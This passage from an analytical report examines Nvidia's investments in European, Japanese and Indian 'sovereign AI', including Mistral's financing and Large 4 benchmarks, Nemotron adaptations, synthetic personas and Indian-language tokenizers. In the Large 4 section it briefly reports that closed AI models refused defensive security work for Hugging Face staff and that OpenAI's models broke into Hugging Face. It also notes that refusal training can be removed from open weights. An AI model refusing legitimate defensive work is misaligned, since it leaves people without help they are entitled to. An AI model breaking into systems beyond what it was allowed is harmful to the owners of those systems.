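| Spain | Telefónica: a pilot with hundreds of GPUs; an AI factory with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center | no figure |
| Norway | Telenor: a data centre on renewable power | no figure |

Nvidia put the combined computing power of the deployments by Mistral, Domyn, Nebius, Nscale and the telecoms companies at more than 3,000 exaflops, or 3 × 10^21 operations a second. A Blackwell GPU performs at most about 2 × 10^16 operations a second, using the least precise arithmetic it supports, so the total would take about 150,000 GPUs. The first phases in France and Britain add up to 32,000. Most of the total therefore depended on later phases or on machines whose number Nvidia did not give.

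### Mistral's data centres and who pays for them

Mistral received its first GB200 racks in July 2025 and took on its first outside customers in March 2026, according to Mistral's *The frontier AI cloud*. It planned to open a second French site at Les Ulis in the third quarter of 2026. According to W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026), this site will have 10 megawatts of capacity, for running models rather than training them. A third site is under way in Sweden. Mistral wants 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027, nearly four times what the two French sites provide, and a gigawatt by 2030. It is also planning a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France with Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi.

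Seven banks, including Bpifrance, lent Mistral about $830 million for the GB300s at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, calls this the first limited-recourse financing of GPUs in Europe. If the borrower defaults on such a loan, lenders can claim the project's equipment and income but little else. The loan comes to about $60,000 per GPU, including installation and upkeep. At $4 an hour, Mistral would have to rent out each GPU continuously for 20 months to take in that much, and it must also pay for electricity and interest.

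Lenders in this position care greatly about who the tenants are. Gide writes that the capacity "will notably be made available to Nvidia", but doesn't give the terms. Nvidia therefore appears to be a customer of the data centre as well as its supplier and a part-owner of the company that runs it. If Nvidia has committed to renting a fixed share, the arrangement resembles the revenue guarantees that Kress described to investors in August 2026.

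Mistral also raised 3 billion euros by selling shares in September 2026, at a valuation of more than 21 billion euros. Samsung led the round, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. One of the two co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes to the European Commission. Luxembourg also bought shares, as did Nvidia, which was already a shareholder. Mistral does not give the size of Nvidia's stake.

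### Large 4

Mistral previewed its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and its training text covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it from scratch over about two months. On 4,000 GPUs that is roughly 5.9 million GPU-hours, 23 times what Soofi S took, and about $23 million at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. If the chips worked at the same average speed as in the Soofi run, the training compute was:

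4,000 GPUs × (5.3 × 10^6 seconds) × (5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is slightly above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, though the true figure could easily be half or double.

Few other French developers work as independently of Nvidia's models and software as Mistral does. LINAGORA trained its Luciole models on a public supercomputer with Nvidia's Nemotron and NeMo libraries, and H Company builds its software agents on Nemotron itself. Mistral still gets some technical help from Nvidia, which describes optimisations that let Mistral's previous model, Large 3, run efficiently across a rack of GB200s. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on European infrastructure "with clear lineage from inception to release". But the release consists of weights, so outsiders cannot trace the training text as they could for Soofi S.

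Mistral published these scores, in per cent, against three Chinese open-weight models:

| Test | Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command line) | 41 | 40 | 31 | 21 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code fit for a real project) | 19.7 | 17.8 | 19.3 | 17.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index (finding and fixing flaws) | 51 | 36 | 57 | 41 |

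The coding claim is correct, by a narrow margin. The preview had scored 28% on Terminal-Bench, and Mistral credits the gain to three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the approaches that work. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, also told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Mistral's own chart contradicts him, with DeepSeek's model at 57% and another open model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at 56%.

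Closed models remain well ahead. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench, and graders in blind comparisons preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's on 78% of prompts. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. The released version uses 30% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench, which narrows the cost gap but does not close it.

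Mistral's best argument for Large 4 is that nobody can withdraw it, which is also true of Soofi S. The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models lasted nearly three weeks, and Stock says that companies in regulated industries now ask about business continuity first. Closed models also often refuse defensive security work that resembles an attack. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's models, which refused, so they switched to a Chinese open model.

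Keeping a copy of Large 4 is easy, but running it takes more hardware than running Soofi S. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill a terabyte of memory, so a customer needs most of a server with eight B200s, which a bank or a ministry can afford.

Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests. The figure applies to the model as Mistral supplies it, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

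### The Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia founded the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March 2026 to build open models with other developers. NVIDIA (2026) gives each founding member a part:

| Member | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | the computers, through its DGX Cloud service, and joint work on the base model |
| Mistral | joint work on the base model, and experience of training large ones |
| Black Forest Labs | images and other media |
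| Cursor | test data and requirements from its programming tool |
| LangChain | tool use and long tasks for software agents |
| Perplexity | model development, and experience with search products |
| Reflection AI | work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Indian languages and speech |
| Thinking Machines Lab | data |

Mistral and Nvidia build the base model together. The other members then supply data, tests and specialist knowledge for its post-training. Nvidia will release the result openly and use it as the foundation of Nemotron 4, the next generation of its own models. In October 2026 Nvidia was still releasing versions of Nemotron 3.5. Briski (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* that these versions already draw on the members' data and research.

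The founding announcement contains no rules on ownership, voting or who chooses the training data. In practice Nvidia has the stronger position, because it provides the computers and the model family carries its name. Members keep control of what they build separately. NAVER Cloud (2026), a South Korean company that joined in June, says it contributes only source code to Nemotron and still fully owns its own model. Once the joint model is released, anyone can keep and change a copy, but Nvidia will probably decide whether and when to release a successor.

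Mistral and Nvidia have different interests in this work. Mistral gets to train on a cluster it does not have to buy, and its engineers gain experience they can use on later models. But Mistral makes its money from models and cloud services, and it is helping Nvidia give away a competitor to Mistral's own Large 4. Nvidia sells chips whichever model a customer picks.

### Huang's tour and the Berlin conference

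In mid-October 2026, about a month before he resigned, Huang toured Europe announcing investments. *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that he promised $2 billion of new deals within a week, on top of $8 billion over the previous year.

In Paris, Huang announced stakes in Doctolib (healthcare software), Genesis AI (robotics), Pigment (business planning) and Entalpic (new materials). Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) lists Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane in Britain, and its *Nvidia invests in four German startups* (2026) adds four more. That makes 13, though in Berlin Huang counted 14 in one week, according to trend.at's *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht großes Robotik-Potenzial in Europa* (2026). These stakes account for a small part of the $10 billion, which covers the whole year. Nvidia put three times that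 $10 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 alone, according to Dina's *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week* (2026).

Nvidia also donated $250M of computing power to Britain, according to the headline of Tech.eu's *Nvidia to invest in four French startups, makes $250M UK compute donation* (2026). In Sweden, Huang presented a supercomputer backed by the country's leading industrialists and compared it to a "time machine" for research, according to *Nvidia's global power play* (Basu, 2026). In Germany, he urged Chancellor Merz to regulate less, arguing that there is nothing to regulate if the industry does not thrive.

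At the Berlin conference on 21 October, Huang introduced the Vera Rubin DSK Pod, a computing centre delivered in a box like a shipping container. ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026) reports his claim that it cuts the time needed to set up a data centre from months to days. That may be true of the assembly, but a buyer still needs a site, a grid connection and a place in the queue for chips, which usually take much longer to obtain. Nvidia also offered a "sovereign" package of its chips and new open-weight models, as well as OpenShell, a free program that confines software agents and blocks actions that break a company's rules.

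### Does Nvidia finance its own demand?

Basu reports that investors are scrutinising a circular flow of money, in which Nvidia helps finance the companies that buy its chips. If much of the demand comes from Nvidia's own money, sales could fall quickly once it stops investing. Nvidia's European investments are too small to explain much of its sales. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so even if a year's European investment of $10 billion all came back as orders, it would cover less than a tenth of one quarter's sales. Not all of it will come back, since Doctolib and Pigment sell software and need few GPUs compared with Mistral.

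Mistral's case is mixed. Banks lent it the money for the GB300s, and Nvidia was one of more than twenty investors in the September round. But Nvidia also appears to be renting some of the machines it sold, and neither company has published how much of Mistral's cloud income comes from Nvidia. That figure would be more informative than the size of Nvidia's shareholding.

The objection that Nvidia deepens Europe's dependence is harder to answer. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation critical of Nvidia's investments, cites estimates that Nvidia still has more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Butcher (2026), in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*, notes that the new British and French stakes all fit Nvidia's own strategy. A start-up with Nvidia as an investor has one more reason to write its software for Nvidia's chips.

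Nvidia's defenders reply that European developers lack alternatives. "The big bottleneck is compute," said Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the investment firm General Catalyst in Berlin. Her firm owns shares in Mistral, so she has an interest in the answer, but she is right about the shortage, as Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. The defence is weaker for capital. Mistral also found Samsung, a European fund and the chip-equipment maker ASML to invest in it, and could probably have done without Nvidia's money. A young robotics or materials company has fewer offers. In either case the dependence comes mainly from the chip market, since Mistral would still order its next GPUs from Nvidia even if Nvidia sold all its European shares.

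### The EU's gigafactories

The European Union funds a network of "AI factories", supercomputing centres where start-ups and researchers can get computing time. In 2025 the European Commission proposed adding up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and set a target of 20 billion euros to support them. Each gigafactory would have more than five times as many GPUs as Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and could in principle repeat the training of Large 4 in two and a half days.

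The gigafactories have progressed more slowly than the private sites. By June 2026, Mistral's first 18,000 GPUs were running, while a consortium of eight French companies had only submitted a bid to host a gigafactory. Huang predicted in June 2025 that Europe's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years, according to investingLive's *Europe has now awakened to the importance of AI data factories* (2025). Gigafactories still at the bidding stage a year later can contribute little to that growth by mid-2027.

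Public ownership would give European governments a say in who uses the machines and at what price, but it would not by itself change who makes them. In *Sanctuaries or Cathedrals*, Renda and Kyosovska (2025) treat reliance on a single supplier of AI chips as a question of European sovereignty in its own right. Some of the manufacturing is moving to Europe, though the chips will still be Nvidia's. Foxconn will build Vera Rubin racks in the Czech Republic, and the French computer maker Bull will complete and test them in Angers.

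## Japan: adapting Nemotron to a national language

The German consortium trained Soofi S from scratch, although most of the training text came from Nvidia. Starting from a finished open model is cheaper, and Nvidia used Japan to demonstrate this approach. In February 2026 it released Nemotron Nano 9B v2 Japanese, which its Japanese subsidiary had made by further training an existing Nemotron model. The model belongs to Nvidia and is Japanese only in language. But Nvidia also published most of the training recipe so that others could do the same, and Japanese companies use parts of the same toolkit in models they supply to their government.

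### From an open model to a Japanese one

Nvidia started with Nemotron Nano 9B v2, a model with 9 billion parameters that it had cut down from one with 12 billion so that it would run on a single modest GPU. Only four of its layers reread all the earlier text. Mamba-2 layers, like those in Soofi S, do the rest of that work more cheaply. According to NVIDIA (2026), the adaptation had two stages:

| Stage | Japanese text | Text from Nvidia's general collections |
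|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Wikipedia, two collections of web pages, and out-of-copyright literature from the online library Aozora Bunko | Nemotron-CC-v2.1 (mostly English web pages) and Nemotron-Pretraining-Specialized-v1 (science, reasoning and similar material) |
| Post-training | synthetic examples of tool use | Nemotron-Post-Training-v3 (general examples of good answers) |

Continued pretraining can make a model lose skills it already has. Many of the same parameters help it write both Python and Japanese, so training only on Japanese text can improve its Japanese while making its Python worse. Nvidia therefore mixed in its general collections. If the model gets worse at English or code, its errors on that material grow, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce them.

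Nvidia lists the datasets but not how many tokens it took from each, so a developer who wants to repeat this in Thai has to find the right proportions by experiment. The experiments are cheap. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 3,750 hours on one Hopper GPU, which would cost about $11,000 at $3 an hour.

In post-training, the model learned from example conversations with good answers. When a model uses a tool, it often outputs a structured command that a program can run, such as a timetable search with the stations and date filled in. Nvidia's model card lists 4 billion tokens of new Japanese tool-use examples, generated by two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Chinese and American models therefore generated these Japanese examples for a model that Nvidia offers as a starting point for Japanese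 sovereign AI. Nvidia reports that the examples also improved the model's knowledge of Japan and its ability to follow instructions. Confirming this would require a comparison with a version trained without them.

### How well the Japanese model does

On its release, the model ranked first among those with fewer than 10 billion parameters on the Nejumi Leaderboard 4, a Japanese ranking that combines about 40 tests. The model card compares it with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that was then almost a year old. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

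| Test, in Japanese | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 Japanese | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.711 | 0.690 |
| Avoiding invented facts (HalluLens) | 0.960 | 0.800 |
| Truthfulness (JTruthfulQA) | 0.498 | 0.433 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 0.649 | 0.608 |
| Following instructions (M-IFEval) | 0.632 | 0.619 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.892 | 0.906 |
| Standard Japanese language tasks, no examples given (Jaster) | 0.732 | 0.736 |
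| The same, two examples given | 0.736 | 0.747 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench) | 0.025 | 0.075 |

Nvidia's model beat Qwen3-8B only narrowly, even though Nvidia had specially trained it in Japanese. Qwen3-8B was slightly better at conversation and at the standard language tasks, which test Japanese most directly. In an unweighted average of the twelve tests on Nvidia's model card, the test for invented facts alone accounts for nearly 60% of its model's lead. Neither model can repair software to any useful extent.

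Little evidence about the model comes from outside Nvidia. Morishige (2026), in *I tried NVIDIA's official Japanese-enhanced LLM Nemotron 9B-v2-Japanese in various cases*, measured 91.2% on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where guessing would score 20%. The model's clearest advantage is speed. In Nvidia's tests, the original English-centred version, which has the same architecture, produced up to six times the output of Qwen3-8B. The Japanese version can serve about 30 people at once on a Jetson Thor, a small computer meant for robots, according to NVIDIA's developer tutorial, *Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2-Japanese の推論チュートリアル*.

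The tutorial also includes a mistake the model made when Nvidia's engineers asked which prefecture is famous for Soka rice crackers. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model correctly answered Saitama. With reasoning switched on, it worked through the question in English, transcribed Soka (草加) as Kusatsu (草津), a hot-spring town in Gunma whose name starts with the same character, and concluded that the answer was Gunma. Its final answer, in Japanese, named Saitama after all but added that the crackers from Kusatsu are better known. One question cannot show how often this happens, but it shows how a model can write fluent Japanese and still lose a distinction any Japanese reader can see, because its reasoning is in another language. The tutorial prints the whole exchange to show that users can follow the model's reasoning, but does not mention the error.

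### Nemotron-Personas, from the census to a training example

Nvidia's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* explains that asking a language model for ten thousand customer queries produces variations on the same few imaginary customers. Nvidia addresses this by putting a different invented person, called a persona, into each request. It now has collections of personas for seven countries, including South Korea. The 6 million personas advertised in Nvidia's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan* (2025) are based on 1 million invented adults, each with six descriptions covering their work, sports, taste in the arts, travel, cooking and general outlook.

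The official statistics come in through a probabilistic graphical model. With 47 prefectures, some 80 ages and over 1,500 occupations, a table of every possible combination of traits would have more cells than Japan has people, so no census could fill it. A graphical model replaces it with several smaller tables, each of which gives the odds of one trait for people who share a few others. A simplified version for Japan looks like this, where the bar means "given":

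P(profile) = P(prefecture) × P(sex, age | prefecture) × P(education | prefecture, sex, age) × P(marital status | sex, age) × P(occupation | prefecture, sex)

NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (ja_JP)*, which documents an extended version of the dataset, names the Japanese census as the source of the population figures and a genealogy website as the source of the names. To create a person, the program draws one trait at a time, and each draw changes the odds for the next. Here is one invented person, with round numbers made up for the purpose:

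| Trait | Result of the draw | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prefecture | Niigata | 1.7% |
| Sex and age | woman, 58 | 0.8% |
| Education | finished high school | 50% |
| Marital status | married | 75% |
| Occupation | care worker | 6% |

Multiplying these gives about 3 in a million, so the dataset would contain about three such women.

The program also gives her a personality. For each of five traits that psychologists commonly measure, it draws a score from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. She gets 68 for conscientiousness ("very high"), 41 for extraversion ("low"), and average scores for the other three. The program then replaces each score with a stock sentence, because a language model can make better use of a description such as "generally reserved" than of a number.

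The language model gpt-oss-120b then receives the profile and a name, Mayumi Honma. It first fills in a form with her cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. It might write that she grew up on a rice farm, is good with dementia patients, hopes to qualify as a care manager and makes her own pickles. Its instructions are to be specific, keep the details consistent and avoid stereotypes. It then condenses all this into the six descriptions. For travel, it might write that Mayumi Honma plans visits to her daughter in Sendai weeks ahead and avoids crowded trains.

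Nvidia describes how it turns such personas into tool-use examples for another Nemotron model, and says it used a closely related method for the Japanese one. One language model receives the persona and a list of tools and plays the user, while a second plays the assistant. The first model, playing Mayumi Honma, might write that her night shift in Nagaoka ends at nine on Friday and that she wants to be in Sendai by three without changing trains more than once. Without the persona, it would more likely have asked for a morning train from Tokyo to Osaka. The assistant has to search the timetable with the right stations, date, latest arrival and number of changes, and then explain the result in suitably polite Japanese. The transcript goes into the training set.

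### What the personas miss

Nvidia acknowledges in its documentation that the small tables leave out some connections. In the Japanese data, a person's occupation does not depend on education once prefecture and sex are known. If 25% of the women in a prefecture have a university degree, then 25% of its female doctors will have one, although every doctor in Japan has been to medical school. The dataset can therefore match the census exactly on the number of graduates and the number of doctors even if most of its doctors never went to university. Nvidia's automatic checks on the output may catch some of these cases, and the language model may obscure others by writing descriptions that avoid the contradiction.

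The American data has a different gap. According to NVIDIA, occupation in this data does not depend on postcode once education, age and sex are known, so a fisherman is as likely to live in the desert as on the coast. Each simplification is reasonable where data is limited, but they produce different kinds of unrealistic people, and a developer who combines several national collections gets all of them.

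The personality scores raise a similar doubt because, as Nvidia describes them, they follow the same bell curve for everyone. In surveys, older people tend to be more conscientious than younger people, and people in some occupations are more outgoing than those in others.

The writing model's assumptions are harder to check than the statistics. The census can supply the right number of 58-year-old care workers in Niigata, but it does not record what they cook or how they would complain about a late train. The writing model, gpt-oss-120b, fills in those details from its training data. If it describes most older women in the countryside as making pickles, the dataset could contain tens of thousands of pickle-makers and still match the census. Macnica, a Japanese technology distributor that had the personas answer a mock survey, concluded that it still needed to verify whether the personas influenced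 the answers in a valid way. The collection also leaves out everyone under 18, which matters for a model meant for schools.

Despite these gaps, the personas can still be useful as training material, because even an implausible one, such as a doctor without a degree, can be used to generate a good question about trains. The gaps matter more if a ministry uses the personas to stand in for the public, for example to test reactions to a new policy.

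### One measured gain

The best published result comes from NTT DATA, the IT services arm of the telecoms group NTT, which wanted a model to answer legal questions but had few examples to train it on. Fujita, Ogushi and colleagues report in *「データ不足」の壁を越える* ("Beyond the wall of data scarcity") that accuracy rose from 15.3% to 79.3% after training with the help of the Japanese personas. According to *From Scarcity to Scale*, the English version, NTT DATA started with 450 examples and expanded them to 138,000, about 300 for each original. The company also found that it could skip continued pretraining, which saved computing power.

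The gain is large, but it reflects the whole procedure, not just the personas. The starting score of 15.3% suggests that the model had barely seen the material the questions covered, and 138,000 examples on the subject would have helped a great deal with or without personas. To isolate the effect of the personas, NTT DATA would have to train a second model on the same number of synthetic questions written without them. Six of the eight authors also created the persona dataset, so an independent replication would be useful.

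### How much Japanese developers take from Nvidia

In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a list of Japanese companies and laboratories that were "adopting" Nemotron. The word covers very different degrees of dependence, partly because Nvidia now applies the name Nemotron to datasets and software libraries as well as models. Apart from the chips, the main model developers took the following:

| Model | Where it started | What came from Nvidia |
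|---|---|---|
| Stockmark's document-reading model | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | the model itself |
| Swallow (Institute of Science Tokyo) | existing open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 | training data and software |
| Sarashina (SB Intuitions) | the company's own training | training software |
| tsuzumi 2 (NTT) | the company's own training | personas, for extra training examples |

Stockmark depends on Nvidia the most. Its model reads business documents in Japanese, and its other abilities all come from the Nemotron model it is built on. If Nvidia stopped publishing Nemotron models, Stockmark would have to repeat its work on another company's model to keep up. It sells to manufacturers and energy companies, and develops its products under a national programme to support generative AI.

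The Swallow models are the most similar to Nvidia's own Japanese model, since the institute also continued pretraining existing models in Japanese. Osaki, in *Japan Tech Leaders Supercharge Sovereign AI With NVIDIA AI Enterprise and Omniverse*, presented an early version built on Llama 3.1 as part of Japan's progress towards AI sovereignty. The institute has since used Nvidia's datasets to train Swallow while preserving the original models' abilities in English, mathematics and coding. A Swallow model built this way therefore relies on one American company for its base model and another for much of its later training data.

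SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecoms company SoftBank, is in a stronger position. It built a model with 460 billion parameters and used that experience to develop a smaller one, Sarashina mini, which has been available to companies since November 2025. SoftBank (2025) calls both models "homegrown". The Nvidia components listed in the July announcement are Megatron-LM, which divides training among many GPUs, and NeMo RL, which handles reinforcement learning. Both are open-source, and replacing them would take engineering time but would not change the information the model contains.

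tsuzumi 2 is harder to place. NTT's *LLM tsuzumi* presents it as a domestic model that NTT developed entirely by itself, and brings up the recent lawsuits over newspaper text in that connection. A company that trains from scratch can at least account for what its model has read. Yet NTT DATA has since used the Nemotron personas to add to the model's training data, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote those personas. The amount is small next to the original training. It still means that buyers who care about provenance should ask about post-training data as well as the base model.

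### LLM-jp and the machines behind the models

Japan also has a public counterpart to Soofi S. The National Institute of Informatics, which leads the open research community LLM-jp, trained the LLM-jp-4 models from scratch. The institute's *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*, a summary of the project's results to March 2026, describes a collection of 19.5 trillion tokens, six times the size of the previous generation's. The institute trained the models on about 11.7 trillion of those tokens, then used 5.4 billion tokens of example answers and about 150,000 comparisons between better and worse answers in post-training. It published the training text, the tokenizer and the recipes, and released the models under a licence that permits commercial use.

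On a Japanese conversation test, MT-Bench, the models scored as follows, out of 10:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (about 3 billion active parameters) | 7.82 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 7.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 7.33 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | 7.29 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 7.14 |

GPT-4o was more than two years behind the frontier by late 2026, so beating it is a modest achievement. On a broader set of Japanese tests, LLM-jp-4 did only about as well as Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

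Nvidia's model card also reports an MT-Bench score for Qwen3-8B, but gives it as 0.906, or 9.06 out of 10. The two teams evidently graded differently, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Relative to Qwen3-8B, though, LLM-jp-4 8B did somewhat better at Japanese conversation and Nvidia's adapted model did slightly worse. This weak evidence does not suggest that Japan lost quality by training its own model from scratch.

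It took far more computing power. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the usual estimate is 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (11.7 × 10^12) ≈ 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as Soofi S and about a hundred times what Nvidia's method would take with 100 billion tokens. Japan easily has enough computing power for this. LLM-jp used ABCI 3.0, a supercomputer with 6,128 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs that a state research institute runs near Tokyo for researchers and companies. At the usual speed of a Hopper GPU, the whole machine could train the model in under three days.

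SoftBank has more GPUs than the state's computer. By summer 2025 it had installed over 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, including about 4,000 Blackwell GPUs. NICT, a state research institute that works with SB Intuitions on model safety, counts the company's computers among the largest in Japan (NICT, 2026). The state and SoftBank can therefore each train models of this size without renting computers abroad.

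### What the government itself uses

Japan's Digital Agency runs an AI platform for civil servants called GENAI, or Gennai. In May 2026 it began a trial for about 180,000 staff across the government, and by the end of that month 100,000 of them had access. According to the agency's progress report, *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), it also signed contracts that month to try out five domestic models: SoftBank's Sarashina3 mini, NTT DATA's tsuzumi 2, NEC's cotomi v3, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime from the start-up Preferred Networks.

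For general chat, however, civil servants could choose only among three of Anthropic's Claude models and Amazon's Nova Lite. The domestic model already in regular use was PLaMo's translation system. Nvidia had persuaded the Japanese government to test domestic models by arguing that countries need their own, but the government did not yet rely on them for everyday work.

The Digital Agency wants models that fit Japanese vocabulary and respect Japanese culture and values, and it requires a domestic company to have developed them. Its announcement of the selection, *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), schedules trials until March 2027, a summary of the results in the winter of 2026, and paid contracts for the best models from the following fiscal year. The development rule still allows adaptations of foreign models. Customer Cloud (2026), one of the companies selected in March, lists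 Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B, a Japanese adaptation of Meta's model, among the other winners. Neither that model nor Customer Cloud's own was among the five with contracts in May.

eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) describes a harder test, which the agency planned for September to November. Three of the domestic models would run on servers of the Japanese company Sakura Internet, and civil servants would compare their answers with those of Claude and Nova without knowing which model had written which. This would tell the government more than the public leaderboards can, because the tasks are its own.

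The government plans to keep using foreign models even if the domestic ones do well. A policy document from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications defines AI sovereignty partly as the ability to substitute one model for another and to withstand a cut-off. From fiscal 2027, the government intends to develop a system that picks among Japanese and foreign models for each task and can switch if a supplier fails or withdraws. After the Claude Fable 5 cut-off of June 2026, that is a sensible precaution for a civil service that mostly uses Claude for chat. It also means the domestic models don't have to match Claude, as long as they are good enough to take over in an emergency.

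## India: Sarvam, BharatGen and models for many languages

In Japan, Nvidia adapted its model to a single language with plenty of digital text. India's constitution lists 22 languages from four language families, and most of them have little text online. Even Hindi, the largest, has far less than English. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), Nvidia and AI4Bharat, a research laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, compare an open web collection of over 14 trillion English words with one of about 11 billion Hindi words.

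### What a poor tokenizer costs

Developers build a tokenizer's fixed vocabulary from the pieces of text that occur most often in a sample. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get one token each, but the tokenizer may have to split a Hindi word into single letters, or even into the bytes that encode them. *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (Joshi, Singla and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.64 tokens per Hindi word for Meta's Llama, 1.98 for Google's Gemma and 1.7 for Nvidia's Nemotron-4.

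Suppose a Hindi sentence takes three times as many tokens as its English translation. A provider that charges by the token charges three times as much for the same answer. The model writes one token at a time, so the user waits three times as long, which is a problem on a phone call. The model can also take in only a third as much text at once, because its context window is limited to a fixed number of tokens. Long documents are affected more, because a layer that compares each token with all the earlier ones makes about nine times as many comparisons.

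The table applies this to an answer of 200 English tokens and a context window of 128,000 tokens, assuming a speed of 50 tokens a second and a price of $10 per million tokens. The ratios for the three Indian languages come from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, who used the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4.

| Language | Tokens per English token | Time to answer | Cost of 1,000 answers | Window, in English tokens |
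|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 4 s | $2.00 | 128,000 |
| Example above | 3 | 12 s | $6.00 | 43,000 |
| Hindi | 1.26 | 5 s | $2.52 | 102,000 |
| Odia | 2.93 | 12 s | $5.86 | 44,000 |
| Manipuri | 7.59 | 30 s | $15.18 | 17,000 |

With a recent tokenizer, Odia takes roughly three times as many tokens as English, while Hindi takes only slightly more than English. Most of Odia's excess comes from its script, since Odia written in Latin letters takes only 1.56 tokens per English token.

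A developer who adapts an existing model usually keeps its tokenizer, while one who trains from scratch can design a new one. The Bengaluru start-up Sarvam trained from scratch and designed a tokenizer for all 22 languages. Sarvam's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that this tokenizer needs fewer tokens per word than other open ones, with the largest savings in languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

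### Adapting Nemotron to Hindi

Nvidia tried adapting an existing model in India before it did so in Japan. In October 2024 it released Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi, a version of a 4-billion-parameter model that had been trained on only 20 billion Hindi tokens. Joshi and colleagues continued the base model's pretraining on 400 billion tokens, half Hindi and half English, using 128 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs. That requires about 10^22 FLOP, which would take those chips roughly a week.

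They had only about 40 billion tokens of Hindi from the web. They added 60 billion by machine translation from English, then converted all of it into Latin letters as well, because many Indians type Hindi that way. The results in Hindi were good for such a small model:

| Test in Hindi | Original 4B model | Hindi version | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, %) | 38.7 | 50.5 | 45.9 | 57.4 |
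| Facts about India (out of 5) | 2.72 | 4.15 | 4.02 | 4.23 |
| Open questions (out of 5) | 1.64 | 4.35 | 3.98 | 4.50 |

The base model's score on the English version of the knowledge test fell from 58.6 to 56.4. Joshi and colleagues also tested whether Hindi post-training alone was enough. The original model, post-trained with Hindi examples, scored at most 3.20 on facts about India. The model with Hindi pretraining scored 4.12 even when its post-training was entirely in English. Post-training could make a model chat better in Hindi, but most of the factual knowledge came from pretraining.

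Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT services company, used Nvidia's model to develop Indus 2.0, a model for Hindi and its dialects. The company avoided the cost of training a base model from scratch, but it relied on Nvidia's base model and tokenizer.

Nvidia has since extended the method to all 22 languages. In October 2026, it and AI4Bharat released 2.83 trillion tokens of Indian-language text, all machine-translated from English. They tested part of this text by training a Nemotron Nano model on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. The model's score on questions from Indian examinations rose from 44.4 to 63.2 with text that was already public, and to 64.5 with a mixture that included the new translations. Its score on school mathematics rose from 40.4 to 67.7 with the public text and to 75.7 with the mixture. As with the translated German in Soofi S, the new text helped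 much more with general skills than with knowledge of the country.

The quality of the translations is uncertain. For the twelve larger languages, Gemma 4 both translated the documents and graded the results, and the developers kept those that scored at least 75 out of 100. They used a stricter process for translating test questions, with a pass mark of 98, and native speakers still rejected 27% of a random sample of the questions that had passed. Errors matter less in training text than in a test, but the corpus probably contains many. Nvidia still uses such text in its own products, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an Indian-language training stage for the larger of those two models.

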